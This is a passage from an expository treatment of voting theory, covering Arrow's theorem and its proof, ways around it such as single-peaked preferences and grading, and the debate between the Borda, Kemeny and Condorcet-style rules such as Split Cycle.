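The first step is to show that if every voter puts B first or last, the group ranking must also put B first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. Suppose the group ranking put B anywhere else. Then there would be two other options, A and C, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now let every voter who has A above C move C to just above A. Because B is at one end of every ballot, this does not change any voter's order of A and B, or of B and C. By IIA, the group still has A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity it has A at least as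 high as C. But every voter now puts C above A, so unanimity requires the group to put C above A, which is a contradiction.

Step 2 shows that some voter can move B from the bottom of the group ranking to the top. In the starting profile, every voter ranks B last, so by unanimity the group does too. The voters then move B to the top of their ballots one at a time. At each stage, every ballot has B first or last, so by step 1 the group ranking does too. Once every voter has moved B, unanimity puts it first in the group ranking. There must therefore be a first voter whose move takes B from last to first in the group ranking, and she is the pivotal voter.

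Step 3: the pivotal voter decides the order of any two options other than B. Call them A and C, and suppose that she prefers A to C. Consider these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Those who moved B before the pivotal voter | B first, with A and C below it in any order |
| The pivotal voter | A, then B, then C |
| Those who come after her | A and C in any order, with B last |

Every voter orders A and B as she did just before the pivotal voter's move, when the group ranked B last, so by IIA the group puts A above B. Every voter orders B and C as she did just after that move, when the group ranked B first, so by IIA the group puts B above C. By transitivity, the group puts A above C. The other voters' orders of A and C were arbitrary, and by IIA the positions of B and any further options do not affect how the group orders A and C. The group therefore puts A above C whenever the pivotal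 voter does.

Step 4 is to show that the pivotal voter also decides pairs that include B, such as A and B. Repeating the whole argument with C as the option that moves produces a voter who decides every pair without C, including A and B. But in step 2, the pivotal voter changed the group's order of A and B by changing only her own ballot. That change would have had no effect if somebody else decided the pair, so the two voters must be the same person, and she is a dictator.

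Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that if every voter ranks a pair of options the same way in two profiles, the group does too. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, the group prefers A to B in the profile just before the pivotal voter's move, and B to C in the profile just after it. IIA lets the proof apply both preferences to a third profile that matches the first on A and B and the second on B and C. By transitivity, the group prefers A to C in this third profile, even if every voter except the pivotal one prefers C to A.

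Rules in use avoid dictatorship by violating one of these steps. Under pairwise majority with three voters, the pivotal voter is the second to move B. Let the ballots in step 3 be the three from the majority cycle: B, C, A for the first voter, A, B, C for the second, and C, A, B for the third. Majorities put A above B and B above C, as the proof requires, but a majority also puts C above A.

The Borda rule breaks step 1 instead. If one voter ranks the options B, A, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the scores are A 3, B 2 and C 1. If both voters swap A and C, the scores become C 3, B 2 and A 1. C now beats B, although neither voter changed the order of B and C.

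Arrow's theorem can be read as a generalization of Condorcet's discovery, because any rule that meets the other four requirements must return a cycle on some profile. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that some profile produces a cycle through all the options. This result is stronger because a cycle through every option leaves no best one, whereas a cycle among only three could leave a fourth that beats them all.

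### Restricting the profiles

The conditions conflict only when a group requires all of them. Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, point out that a group can give up any one of four and still meet the rest. It can appoint a king. It can write a fixed ranking into its constitution and ignore unanimous objections to it. It can give up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and use the Borda rule. Or it can use pairwise majority and rely on the voters' preferences being similar enough to avoid a cycle.

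The best-known similarity of this kind is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the options in a line so that every voter likes options less the further they lie from her favourite on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of three bears choosing a temperature for their porridge. Papa's order is hot, warm, cold; Mama's is cold, warm, hot; and Baby's is warm, hot, cold. Each bear has a different favourite, but their preferences are single-peaked on the line from cold to hot. Warm beats both hot and cold by 2 to 1, and hot beats cold by 2 to 1, so the group ranking is warm, hot, cold.

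Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Vlek's *Duncan Black* sets out the theorem for a committee that compares every motion with every other. If the voters are lined up by their favourites, the median voter prefers her favourite to any option on its right. So does everyone whose own favourite lies to its left, because the other option is further along the line in the same direction. Together they are a majority, and the same argument works for options to the left.

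Pairwise majority also produces a transitive ranking in this case. Preferences stay single-peaked when options are removed, so in any set of three options, one beats the other two, which rules out a cycle. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three ballots of the majority cycle are not single-peaked on any line. If voters have single-peaked preferences over three options, nobody ranks the middle one last, but each option comes last on one of those ballots.

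With an even number of voters, ties can still break transitivity. For example, one voter might rank the options C, A, B and another B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. A group can prevent this by adding one fixed, single-peaked ballot from an imaginary "phantom" voter, which makes the number of ballots odd.

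Pairwise majority also works on some profiles that are not single-peaked. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies social choice theory to rankings based on several criteria, draws on a broader condition that Amartya Sen published in 1966. With an odd number of strict ballots, pairwise majority works if every set of three options contains one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last.

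Majority preferences can form a cycle even when we know something about the voters' preferences. Suppose three people are dividing three coins, and each cares only about her own share. They consider three divisions, each listing the first, second and third person's coins in order: (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Two people prefer the second division to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. Black's result also fails when options differ in more than one respect, such as economic and social policy. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) found a partial substitute in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. Under certain conditions, no option can defeat the mean voter's favourite if replacing an option takes a 64 per cent majority.

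Barbaro and Kurella's survey data suggest that political opinions often have some of the single-peaked structure that Black assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this structure.

### Weakening transitivity

A group might require transitivity only for strict preferences, which allows A to tie with C and C to tie with B even though A is above B. Sen showed in 1969 that some rules then meet all of Arrow's other conditions. One such rule puts an option above another only if every voter does, and otherwise ties them. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B, this rule puts A above B and ties C with both.

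Such a rule avoids cycles by leaving most disagreements unresolved. Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind gives power to an oligarchy, a fixed set of voters who get their way whenever they agree and who can each veto any strict preference they oppose. If the oligarchy has one member, that voter is a dictator. If it includes everyone, a single dissenter can prevent even a large electorate from preferring one option to another. Weakening transitivity therefore gives a group few rules it would want to use.

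### Scores in place of rankings

Arrow assumed that the rule receives only rankings. If voters grade the options instead, a rule can meet all of his conditions, restated for grades. With an odd number of voters, one such rule orders the options by their median grade, the middle grade when an option's grades are listed from best to worst. An option's median depends only on its own grades, so the grades for C never affect the comparison of A and B.

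| Voter | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | excellent | good |
| 2 | acceptable | poor |
| 3 | terrible | good |

A's median grade is "acceptable" and B's is "good", so B wins, although voters 1 and 2 prefer A. Median grading avoids Arrow's conflict but can overrule a majority even with only two options. May's theorem does not exclude median grading, because it assumes ballots that record only which option a voter prefers.

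Grades help only if they mean roughly the same thing to different voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters can have very different standards for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Voters must also keep their standards fixed when the options change. If a voter always calls the best available option "excellent", her grades for the others can change when her favourite withdraws, which can change the group's order of them.

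Numerical scores have a similar problem. Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not escape the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people. If one voter's scale runs to 10 and another's to 100, adding their scores favours the second merely because of the scale. Arrow had originally rejected such comparisons. In a 2012 interview, he acknowledged that his theorem did not cover ballots that sort options into classes such as "good" and "bad", and said that such ballots changed "the nature of voting".

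### Does IIA discard useful information?

Maskin argues that IIA is too strict because it prevents a rule from using rankings as evidence of how strongly people feel. He gives an example in which the Borda rule reverses the order of A and B. Per 100 voters, it runs as follows:

| 45 voters | 55 voters | Borda points for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | B, A, C | 145, 110, 45 |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 145, 155, 0 |

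Between the two profiles, 45 voters move C from between A and B to the bottom. Nobody changes her order of A and B, so IIA forbids the reversal. But nobody ranks C first in either profile, so C does not take first places from A or B the way a spoiler does under plurality. Maskin thinks C's position is useful evidence of how strongly a voter prefers A to B, or B to A. Suppose that, apart from a voter's ballot, an observer knows only that she values one of the three options highly, one moderately and one little. If she ranks C between A and B, the difference in value between A and B is the full difference between her top and bottom options. Otherwise, it is only part of that difference. On average, then, voters who put C between A and B have the stronger preference between them.

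The reply is that an observer can infer little about any particular voter from an average. A voter who finds all three options nearly equal may report A, C, B, while one who loves A and detests the other two may report A, B, C. The second voter cares far more about A versus B, but the Borda rule gives her preference for A over B half the weight of the first voter's. The inference also depends on the observer knowing nothing about the options. Maskin defends this assumption by supposing that a society chooses its rule before it knows which options will arise. Once the options are known, two similar ones may sit next to each other on most ballots, and the number of places between options becomes a poor measure of strength of preference.

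Asking people directly how strong their preferences are is not a reliable alternative. Maskin notes that offering someone a choice between A and B can test whether she prefers A, but no comparable test shows how much she prefers it. Her choices between lotteries would also reflect her attitude to risk, and if asked directly, she might exaggerate to gain influence. Maskin sees this as a reason to infer strength from rankings, but it is also a reason to doubt the inference, because nobody can check it against a direct measurement.

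Critics also object to the word "irrelevant". Under IIA, the group's order of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 American presidential election could not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it also could not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that calling both Lincoln and Nader irrelevant stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

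*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) concludes that IIA is probably too strong, and notes that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies it. It discusses a weaker condition under which the results of A and B against other candidates can affect their order, but a change in the margin between two other candidates cannot make B the winner in place of A. Maskin's replacement for IIA lets the number of options between A and B on each ballot affect their order. Both conditions still limit the influence of other candidates to some extent, and usable rules can satisfy them. The case for full IIA is stronger if preventing misreporting is a priority, since the proofs of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem link the two.

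### Two common misreadings

Arrow's theorem implies that every rule must break at least one of the conditions, but rules differ in which ones they break and how often. Plurality and the Kemeny rule both violate IIA, for example. But if the majorities form a ranking without ties, the Kemeny rule returns that ranking, so its order of A and B depends only on how many voters prefer each. It can therefore violate IIA only when at least one of the two profiles being compared has a majority cycle or an exact tie. Plurality violates IIA on the 23-voter profile and the version with C moved to the bottom, even though neither profile has a cycle or a tie.

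The theorem also does not imply that majority cycles are common, and they are rare in the election data described earlier. When majorities form a ranking, as they usually do, pairwise majority gives the group a consistent order that respects unanimity and ranks any two options without regard to the others. This counts against the political scientist William Riker's 1982 argument that Arrow's result makes the idea of government by the will of the people incoherent.

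## Should rankings be counted by position or by pairwise majority?

Arrow's theorem shows that every ranking rule has some fault, but it doesn't help a group choose among the faults. Most proposed rules are either positional rules, which go back to Borda, or pairwise rules, which go back to Condorcet and use only the number of voters who prefer each option to each other option.

The Borda rule belongs to both families, because an option's Borda score is also the total number of votes it gets in its pairwise contests. No other positional rule belongs to both. If two voters cast the opposite ballots A, B, C and C, B, A, their votes cancel out in every pairwise contest. With *s* points for a second place, as before, the two ballots add 1 point each to A and C and 2*s* points to B, so they leave the ranking unchanged only if *s* = ½. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*,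 Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) therefore class the Borda rule with many Condorcet rules as "margin-based", and leave out plurality and instant runoff. The sharpest dispute today is between the Borda rule and the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, which often produce opposite results from the same margins.

### Reinforcement and positional rules

Suppose the eastern and western halves of a town vote separately and both elect A. If they pool their ballots, it seems that A should win again. Theorists call this property reinforcement, or consistency. Their definition allows for ties by requiring that, if any options win in both groups, exactly those options win in the merged group.

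Under a positional rule, a candidate who wins in two separate groups also wins when the groups are merged, because the points add up. This isn't always true under instant runoff. Suppose that in a group of nine voters, three put A first, four put B first and C second, and two put C first and A second. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 5 to 4. In another group of nine, four put A first, four put C first, and one puts B first and A second. B is eliminated, and A beats C by 5 to 4. In the merged group, A has 7 first places, C has 6 and B has 5. B is eliminated, four of B's five ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 10 to 8.

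John Smith in 1973 and H. Peyton Young in 1975 proved that reinforcement and three other conditions together pick out exactly the positional rules. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) gives the other three as anonymity, neutrality between options and continuity. Continuity means that if a group elects only A, enough copies of that group will still elect A after a fixed set of other voters joins them. Plurality with ties broken by Borda score fails continuity. If A and B tie for the most first places and A wins on Borda score, one extra vote for B makes B the winner, however many copies of the original group there are.

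The theorem applies equally to plurality, the Borda rule and anti-plurality, and even to rules that don't give higher places more points. Young had already singled out the Borda rule in 1974 by adding two conditions to neutrality and reinforcement: a lone voter's favourite must win, and all options must tie when every pairwise contest is a tie. Two opposite ballots produce such ties, so second place must be worth exactly half as much as first.

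One can also think of a positional rule as taking an average. *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators* (Fujishige and Nakada, 2026) writes each ballot as a list of points, one number per option. The list with the smallest total squared distance to the ballots is their arithmetic mean, and the rule ranks the options by their points in that mean. For the eleven ballots on Peter, Paul and James, the mean Borda ballot gives Paul 14/11 of a point, Peter 12/11 and James 7/11. Reinforcement follows because the mean of a merged group lies between the means of its parts.

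### The case for pairwise majority

Supporters of pairwise majority point to elections in which most voters preferred another candidate to the winner. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) proposes that one candidate should defeat another only if a majority prefers the first to the second. Plurality voting probably violated this principle in Florida in 2000. George W. Bush won the state, but if most of Ralph Nader's voters preferred Al Gore to Bush, as seems plausible, then so did a majority of all voters. Whenever a Condorcet winner exists, a rule that elects that candidate avoids such results. Pairwise majority also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as long as the majorities form a ranking.

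Supporters of pairwise majority also expect political benefits. Holliday and Pacuit quote a 2017 conjecture by Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen that majority rule may reduce polarization, because a centrist whom few voters rank first could still win as a good compromise. Maskin has since become the most prominent defender of the Borda rule, for reasons given below.

There is a fairness argument as well, but it favours the Borda rule and Condorcet rules equally. Ding and colleagues give an example with a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R:

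| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | D | M | R |
| 3% | D | R | M |
| 32% | R | M | D |
| 28% | M | R | D |

Instant runoff eliminates M and elects R. If the 3 per cent of Democrats who put R just above M swap the two, R still wins. If the same number of R's own supporters make that swap, R has the fewest first places, instant runoff eliminates R, and M wins. The same swap therefore changes the winner when R's supporters make it but not when the Democrats do, whereas under a margin-based rule it has the same effect in both groups.

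### Why a choice rule cannot have both

No choice rule can satisfy reinforcement and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, even if the rule allows ties. An example with nine voters in two groups is enough to show this.

| Group | Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 2 | A | B | C |
| East | 2 | B | C | A |
| East | 2 | C | A | B |
| West | 2 | A | C | B |
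| West | 1 | C | A | B |

The east has a majority cycle, so Condorcet's principle does not determine its winner. Suppose the rule picks A there, alone or in a tie. In the west, A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so A must be the only winner. Reinforcement then requires A to be the only winner when the groups merge. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so Condorcet's principle requires C to win. If the rule picks B or C in the east instead, relabelling the options in the west produces the same contradiction.

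On these nine ballots, A scores 4 + 3*s* and C scores 3 + 4*s*, so every positional rule ranks A above C unless *s* = 1, when they tie. Defenders of the Borda rule think this is the right result. They argue that the six eastern ballots, taken together, treat the three options identically, so those ballots should cancel out and leave the decision to the west. A defender of Condorcet can reply that the eastern voters are not neutral between A and C, since they prefer C by 4 to 2, and that this majority outweighs the western majority of one for A.

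The conflict between Condorcet's principle and reinforcement arises only when majority cycles are possible. An option that beats every other option in each of two groups also does so when the groups are merged, so the two principles are consistent as long as every group has a Condorcet winner. *Voting with Partial Orders* notes that, for the same reason, Smith and Young's conditions no longer imply a positional rule when preferences are single-peaked. Black's median-voter rule also satisfies them in that case.

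### How the Kemeny rule combines the two

The Kemeny rule avoids the conflict because it returns a ranking. For ranking rules, reinforcement means that if some rankings are among the best for both groups, exactly those are best for the merged group. The Kemeny rule has this property because distances add across groups, just as points do. It also always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

On the nine ballots, the Kemeny rule finds three equally good rankings for the east: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Its only ranking for the west is A, C, B. A comes first in one of the east's rankings and in the west's, but the two groups share no full ranking, so reinforcement does not constrain the merged group's ranking, which is C, A, B. A choice rule that uses only the top of the Kemeny ranking necessarily fails reinforcement.

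Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no other rule combines these properties. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) describes the Kemeny rule as "the unique Condorcet extension satisfying neutrality and reinforcement". Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition says that if a majority prefers A to B, the group ranking may not put B immediately above A. If A and B tie, swapping them when they are neighbours in the ranking must give an equally good ranking.

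*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) restates another characterisation of the Kemeny rule, which Young published in 1988. It replaces the Condorcet condition with anonymity, unanimity and a limited form of independence, under which removing the top or bottom option from the group ranking must leave the order of the others unchanged. The Kemeny rule satisfies this independence condition because, once the top option is fixed, the best overall ranking must also contain the best ranking of the rest. So a rule can keep part of IIA without producing a dictator.

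Without a Condorcet condition, reinforcement allows quite different compromises. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies the rule that minimizes the total of squared distances. Suppose 60 per cent of voters submit one ranking, 40 per cent submit another, and the two differ on five pairs. The Kemeny rule adopts the majority's ranking. The squared version chooses a ranking that differs from the majority's on two pairs and from the minority's on three, so that each side has influence in proportion to its size. The paper proves that the squared rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, continuity and a condition requiring such proportional compromises.

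### The most likely true ranking

The Kemeny rule also has a statistical justification. Condorcet thought of voting partly as a search for a correct answer, as on a jury, and Young in 1988 worked out what this implies for rankings. Suppose that a true ranking exists and that each voter orders each pair of options correctly with probability *p*, which is greater than ½, independently of all other judgements. If a voter's judgements form a cycle, she starts again. For any possible true ranking *r*, let *D*(*r*) be its total Kemeny distance to the ballots and *N* the total number of pairwise judgements on them. The probability of the observed ballots is then proportional to

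*p*^(*N* − *D*(*r*)) × (1 − *p*)^*D*(*r*).

Each extra disagreement multiplies the probability of the ballots by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is less than 1, so the ranking with the smallest total distance makes the ballots most likely. In the thirteen-voter cycle described earlier, the Kemeny ranking is Peter, Paul, James, with a total distance of 16. The next smallest is 18, for Paul, James, Peter. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time, the ballots are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, times as likely under the first ranking as under the second.

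The same model can favour the Borda winner if the group needs only the best option. In the original eleven ballots, the Kemeny rule puts Peter first and the Borda rule puts Paul first. If all six rankings are equally likely before the vote and *p* is 0.6, the most likely ranking is Peter, Paul, James, with a probability of about 45 per cent. But adding up the probabilities of the rankings that start with each name gives Paul a 50 per cent chance of being the best and Peter 47 per cent. When *p* is 0.7, Peter leads on both measures. As *p* approaches ½, the option most likely to be best is always the Borda winner, because the contests among the other options average out and only the votes in each option's own contests matter.

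This justification depends on how accurately its model describes voters' errors. Voters who read the same newspapers do not err independently, and two similar options are harder to order than two very different ones. A different model of error leads to a different rule. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019), for example, notes that a generalization of the Kemeny rule, which compares options in larger sets instead of pairs, gives the most likely ranking under a different model. In many elections there is also no true order. Berker and colleagues make this objection for settings where people have legitimate differences of opinion, and add that many attractive rules do not give the best estimate under any model of error.

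### The no-show paradox

The participation criterion requires that a voter who votes sincerely never get a worse result than if she had stayed at home. Positional rules meet it if they break ties by a fixed order. If A would win without her and she prefers A to B, her ballot gives A at least as many points as B, so it cannot help B overtake A.

Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams showed in 1983 that instant runoff violates participation, and named the problem the no-show paradox. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that every choice rule that elects Condorcet winners has the same problem when there are at least four options and 25 voters. The Kemeny rule, with any method of breaking ties, needs only four voters:

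| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

All four options tie here, so a tie-break must choose the winner. Suppose it chooses A, which voter 2 ranks last. If she had not voted, the only best ranking for the other three voters would have been D, A, B, C, and D would have won, so voting made her worse off. The four options are symmetric in this profile, so choosing B, C or D instead would likewise harm the voter who ranks that option last.

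Moulin's proof left open whether 25 voters were necessary. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found the exact number by computer. They turned the requirements into logical conditions and used a program to check whether all of them could hold at once. Listing every profile was impossible, because seven voters can already rank four options in about 4.6 billion ways. They therefore began with rules that depend only on pairwise margins, which leave far fewer cases. From the computer's output they extracted a proof that people can check and that covers all choice rules. With four or more options, the paradox is unavoidable once there are at least 12 voters. With four options and at most 11 voters, some rule elects every Condorcet winner and never punishes anyone for voting.

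The limit is lower for particular rules. For maximin, which elects the option whose worst pairwise result is least bad, it is seven voters. With three options, however, maximin with a fixed tie-break avoids the paradox for any number of voters. The rule that the computer constructed for small groups agrees with maximin in 99.8 per cent of cases, so small groups can avoid the paradox with only a few changes to a familiar rule.

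Moulin's theorem shows that the paradox must occur for some set of ballots, but not that it is common. The theorem also doesn't rule out weaker guarantees. According to Holliday and Pacuit, their own rule, Split Cycle, avoids a stronger version of the paradox, in which adding voters who rank the winner first makes that candidate lose.

### Maskin's case for the Borda rule

Young's derivation of positional rules relies on reinforcement, which Maskin considers a very strong condition. Maskin instead derives the Borda rule by weakening IIA. Under his modified IIA, if each voter ranks A and B in the same order in two profiles, with the same number of candidates between them, the group must also rank A and B the same way in both. This condition excludes plurality and instant runoff, because under those rules a candidate who takes first places from A can change the order of A and B even if no voter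 ranks that candidate between them.

He proves that a continuous ranking rule that gives a result for every profile satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency if and only if it is the Borda rule. Ranking consistency is a weak form of reinforcement that even instant runoff satisfies. It requires only that when several groups produce the same complete ranking without ties, the option at the top of that ranking also comes top when the groups merge.

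The core of the proof uses the three ballots of the majority cycle: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If a third of the voters cast each ballot, the symmetry described earlier forces A and B to tie, because a group that ranked A above B would also have to rank B above C and C above A.

On two of these ballots, A is immediately above B. On the other, B is two places above A. Under modified IIA, only the proportions of these two kinds of ballot can affect the order of A and B, so A and B tie whenever two thirds of the voters put A one place above B and the rest put B two places above A. By positive responsiveness, A is then ahead if more than two thirds of the voters put A above B, and B is ahead if fewer do. This matches the Borda rule, under which two voters with a gap of one place balance one voter with a gap of two, although none of the conditions specifies that weighting.

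To cover every profile with three options, Maskin shows that if A and B have equal Borda scores, the profile can be treated, for the purpose of comparing them, as a mixture of four simple profiles in which they must tie by symmetry. He then has to show that they also tie in the mixture, but ranking consistency applies only to rankings without ties. He therefore changes the simple profiles slightly so that all of them rank A above B, and ranking consistency requires the mixture to do the same. Slight changes in the other direction put B above A in the mixture. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that A and B tie.

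He assumes a continuum of voters, in which any proportion is possible, because the proof works by locating exact ties. As opinion moves gradually from A to B, a continuous rule must pass through such a tie. Four voters cannot divide into thirds, and a small electorate's ranking can switch from A above B to B above A without a tie in between.

Each condition is necessary, as Maskin shows by naming a rule that fails only that one:

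| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| Every profile allowed | Pairwise majority |
| Modified IIA | Instant runoff |
| Anonymity | Borda rule with more weight for some voters |
| Neutrality | Borda rule with extra points for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | A rule that always ties all options |
| Ranking consistency | A rule by Gabriel Gendler for three options |
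| Continuity | Borda rule altered on a single kind of profile |

### Finite electorates and rules other than Borda

Maskin left open whether his theorem holds for a finite number of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition in Finite Societies*, prove that it does if a robustness condition replaces continuity. Under this condition, a small change in voters' preferences cannot change the result too much.

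Gendler investigated what happens without ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that meet modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, unanimity and positive responsiveness but are not the Borda rule. Such rules exist for a continuum of voters and also for large enough finite electorates. The one that Maskin quotes shows how they work. Let *b*₂ and *b*₁ be the shares of voters who put A two places and one place above B, and *b*₋₂ and *b*₋₁ the shares who put B above A by the same gaps. The Borda rule puts A above B if

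(2*b*₂ − *b*₋₁) + (*b*₁ − 2*b*₋₂) > 0.

Gendler's rule multiplies the first bracket by 6 + *b*₂ + *b*₋₁ and the second by 6 + *b*₁ + *b*₋₂ before adding them. Suppose 36 of 100 voters put A two places above B, 54 put B one place above A, and 10 put B two places above A. B leads by two Borda points, but Gendler's rule puts A ahead, because the multipliers are 6.9 and 6.1 and the sum is 6.9 × 0.18 − 6.1 × 0.20, or about 0.02. Since the multipliers always lie between 6 and 7, this rule can disagree with the Borda rule only in fairly close comparisons.

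The exceptions disappear with four or more options. Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that, with finitely many voters, only three rules then satisfy modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda rule, its reverse, and the rule that always ties everything. Of these, only the Borda rule satisfies unanimity. On each ballot, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so a rule must treat small and large gaps consistently to keep the group ranking transitive. More options create longer gaps and more of these constraints. With a continuum of voters, some strange rules survive unless one adds a technical condition, which unanimity implies.

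Together, these results strengthen Maskin's original theorem by showing that his conclusion depends much less on ranking consistency, continuity and a continuum of voters than it first appeared to. For most elections with more than three options, accepting modified IIA along with equal treatment of voters and options in effect means accepting the Borda rule. The debate therefore depends on whether modified IIA is reasonable.

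### Coherent IIA and Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit think it is not. They agree with Maskin that full IIA is too strong, but for a different reason. In their view, a majority for A over B is enough for A to defeat B when the voters' majorities form a ranking, but may not be enough when A and B are part of a cycle. They call overlooking this "The Fallacy of IIA" and argue that modified IIA rests on the same error.

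Their objection requires four options, and the four ballots from the no-show example can illustrate it. On those ballots, the options must all tie by symmetry. Now let voters 3 and 4 change their ballots to A, B, C, D:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |

No voter has changed her order of A and B or the number of options between them. Modified IIA therefore requires A and B to tie here too, although three of the four voters have the same full ranking, with A first. The Borda rule ties them at 9 points each. If a fifth option, E, is added just below D on every ballot, B wins by 13 points to 12.

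Holliday and Pacuit propose their own replacement, Coherent IIA. Under this rule, if A defeats B in one profile, A must still defeat B in a second profile where every voter orders the two as before and the pairwise margins change only because other options are removed or majorities between other pairs are weakened. These changes cannot create a new cycle or strengthen an old one. A new cycle may cancel A's defeat of B, but no change in the other options can make B defeat A.

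This condition leads to Split Cycle, a rule that discards the win or wins with the smallest margin in each majority cycle and counts all the remaining majority wins as defeats. An option that no other option defeats is a winner. In the thirteen-voter cycle, Peter beats Paul by 3 votes, Paul beats James by 5, and James beats Peter by 1. Split Cycle discards James's win, so nobody defeats Peter, and he is elected. A Condorcet winner is not in any cycle, so it defeats all the other options.

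The characterisation requires five conditions besides Coherent IIA: the rule is anonymous and neutral; every profile has at least one undefeated option; duplicating every voter removes no defeats; gaining support in a two-option contest never harms the winner; and adding two voters with opposite ballots has no effect. Several rules meet all six conditions, including one under which no option ever defeats another. Split Cycle is the most decisive of them, in that any defeat under another of these rules is also a defeat under Split Cycle.

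The proof uses the same balanced cycle as Maskin's. Suppose some rule meets the conditions and lets A defeat B where Split Cycle does not. Then A's win over B is no larger than any other win in some cycle. If we remove every option outside that cycle and shrink the other wins until all are equal, A must still defeat B, by Coherent IIA. But the cycle is now symmetrical, so each option must defeat the next, which leaves no undefeated option. Both sides thus accept that a balanced cycle is a tie. Maskin extends that tie to every profile with the same gaps between A and B, while Holliday and Pacuit extend it only to profiles with a cycle in which A's win over B is among the weakest.

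Split Cycle achieves its independence by giving up a complete ranking. In the thirteen-voter example, Peter defeats Paul and Paul defeats James, but Peter does not defeat James, so the defeats are not transitive. With four or more options, several may remain undefeated even when no margins are equal, and the group then needs a tie-break. Split Cycle is therefore less useful than the Kemeny or Borda rule to someone who must publish a full ranking.

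The two sides also disagree about what counts as a spoiler. Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result between two others by moving from last place to first on some ballots, and modified IIA rules that out. Holliday and Pacuit use a broader definition. Suppose three voters prefer A to C and two prefer C to A, so A wins. Then B enters, and three voters rank the candidates A, C, B while two rank them C, B, A. The Borda rule now gives C 7 points, A 6 and B 2, so C wins. B has no first places and loses to A by a majority, but B's entry still makes A lose the election. Holliday and Pacuit's definition seems closer to what most people mean by a spoiler, because A's supporters lose whichever way B changes the result.

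### Is a gap on the ballot evidence of intensity?

The disagreement is about how much one voter may contribute to the contest between A and B. Pairwise majority gives every voter one vote, while the Borda rule gives the option she prefers a one-point lead for each place she ranks it above the other. In the four-voter example above, the voter who ranks the options B, C, D, A therefore counts three times as much in this contest as each voter who ranks them A, B, C, D.

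Maskin's defence is that, on average, a wider gap indicates a stronger preference. As the previous section described, that inference is weak for individual voters. Even if it holds, it only compares two possible preferences of the same voter. The Borda rule also needs a comparison between people, since it lets one voter's gap of two places cancel two other voters' gaps of one. Maskin acknowledges that none of his conditions refers to such comparisons and that they emerge only when all the conditions are combined. Someone who doubts the comparison can therefore treat the theorem as a reason to reject modified IIA.

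Ding and colleagues argue that a swap at the top of a ballot should count for more than one lower down if the designer of a rule knows that voters care more about the difference between their first and second choices than about the difference between their second and third. The same is true if the designer knows that voters have a favourite but order the others by tossing a coin. Either case would support a positional rule other than Borda's, perhaps even plurality. Without such knowledge, they argue, fairness requires treating all swaps between neighbours on a ballot equally. The Borda rule and Condorcet rules both do this, so this kind of fairness gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

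Gaps are also poorer evidence of intensity when people can influence them. A voter can widen the gap between two favourites by falsely ranking weak options between them, and whoever nominates the options can widen it by adding more that fall between the two. Later sections examine both problems. The argument from intensity is strongest when the options are fixed in advance and are not near-copies of one another, and when voters have no reason to misreport their rankings.

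### Choosing the rule by its consistency

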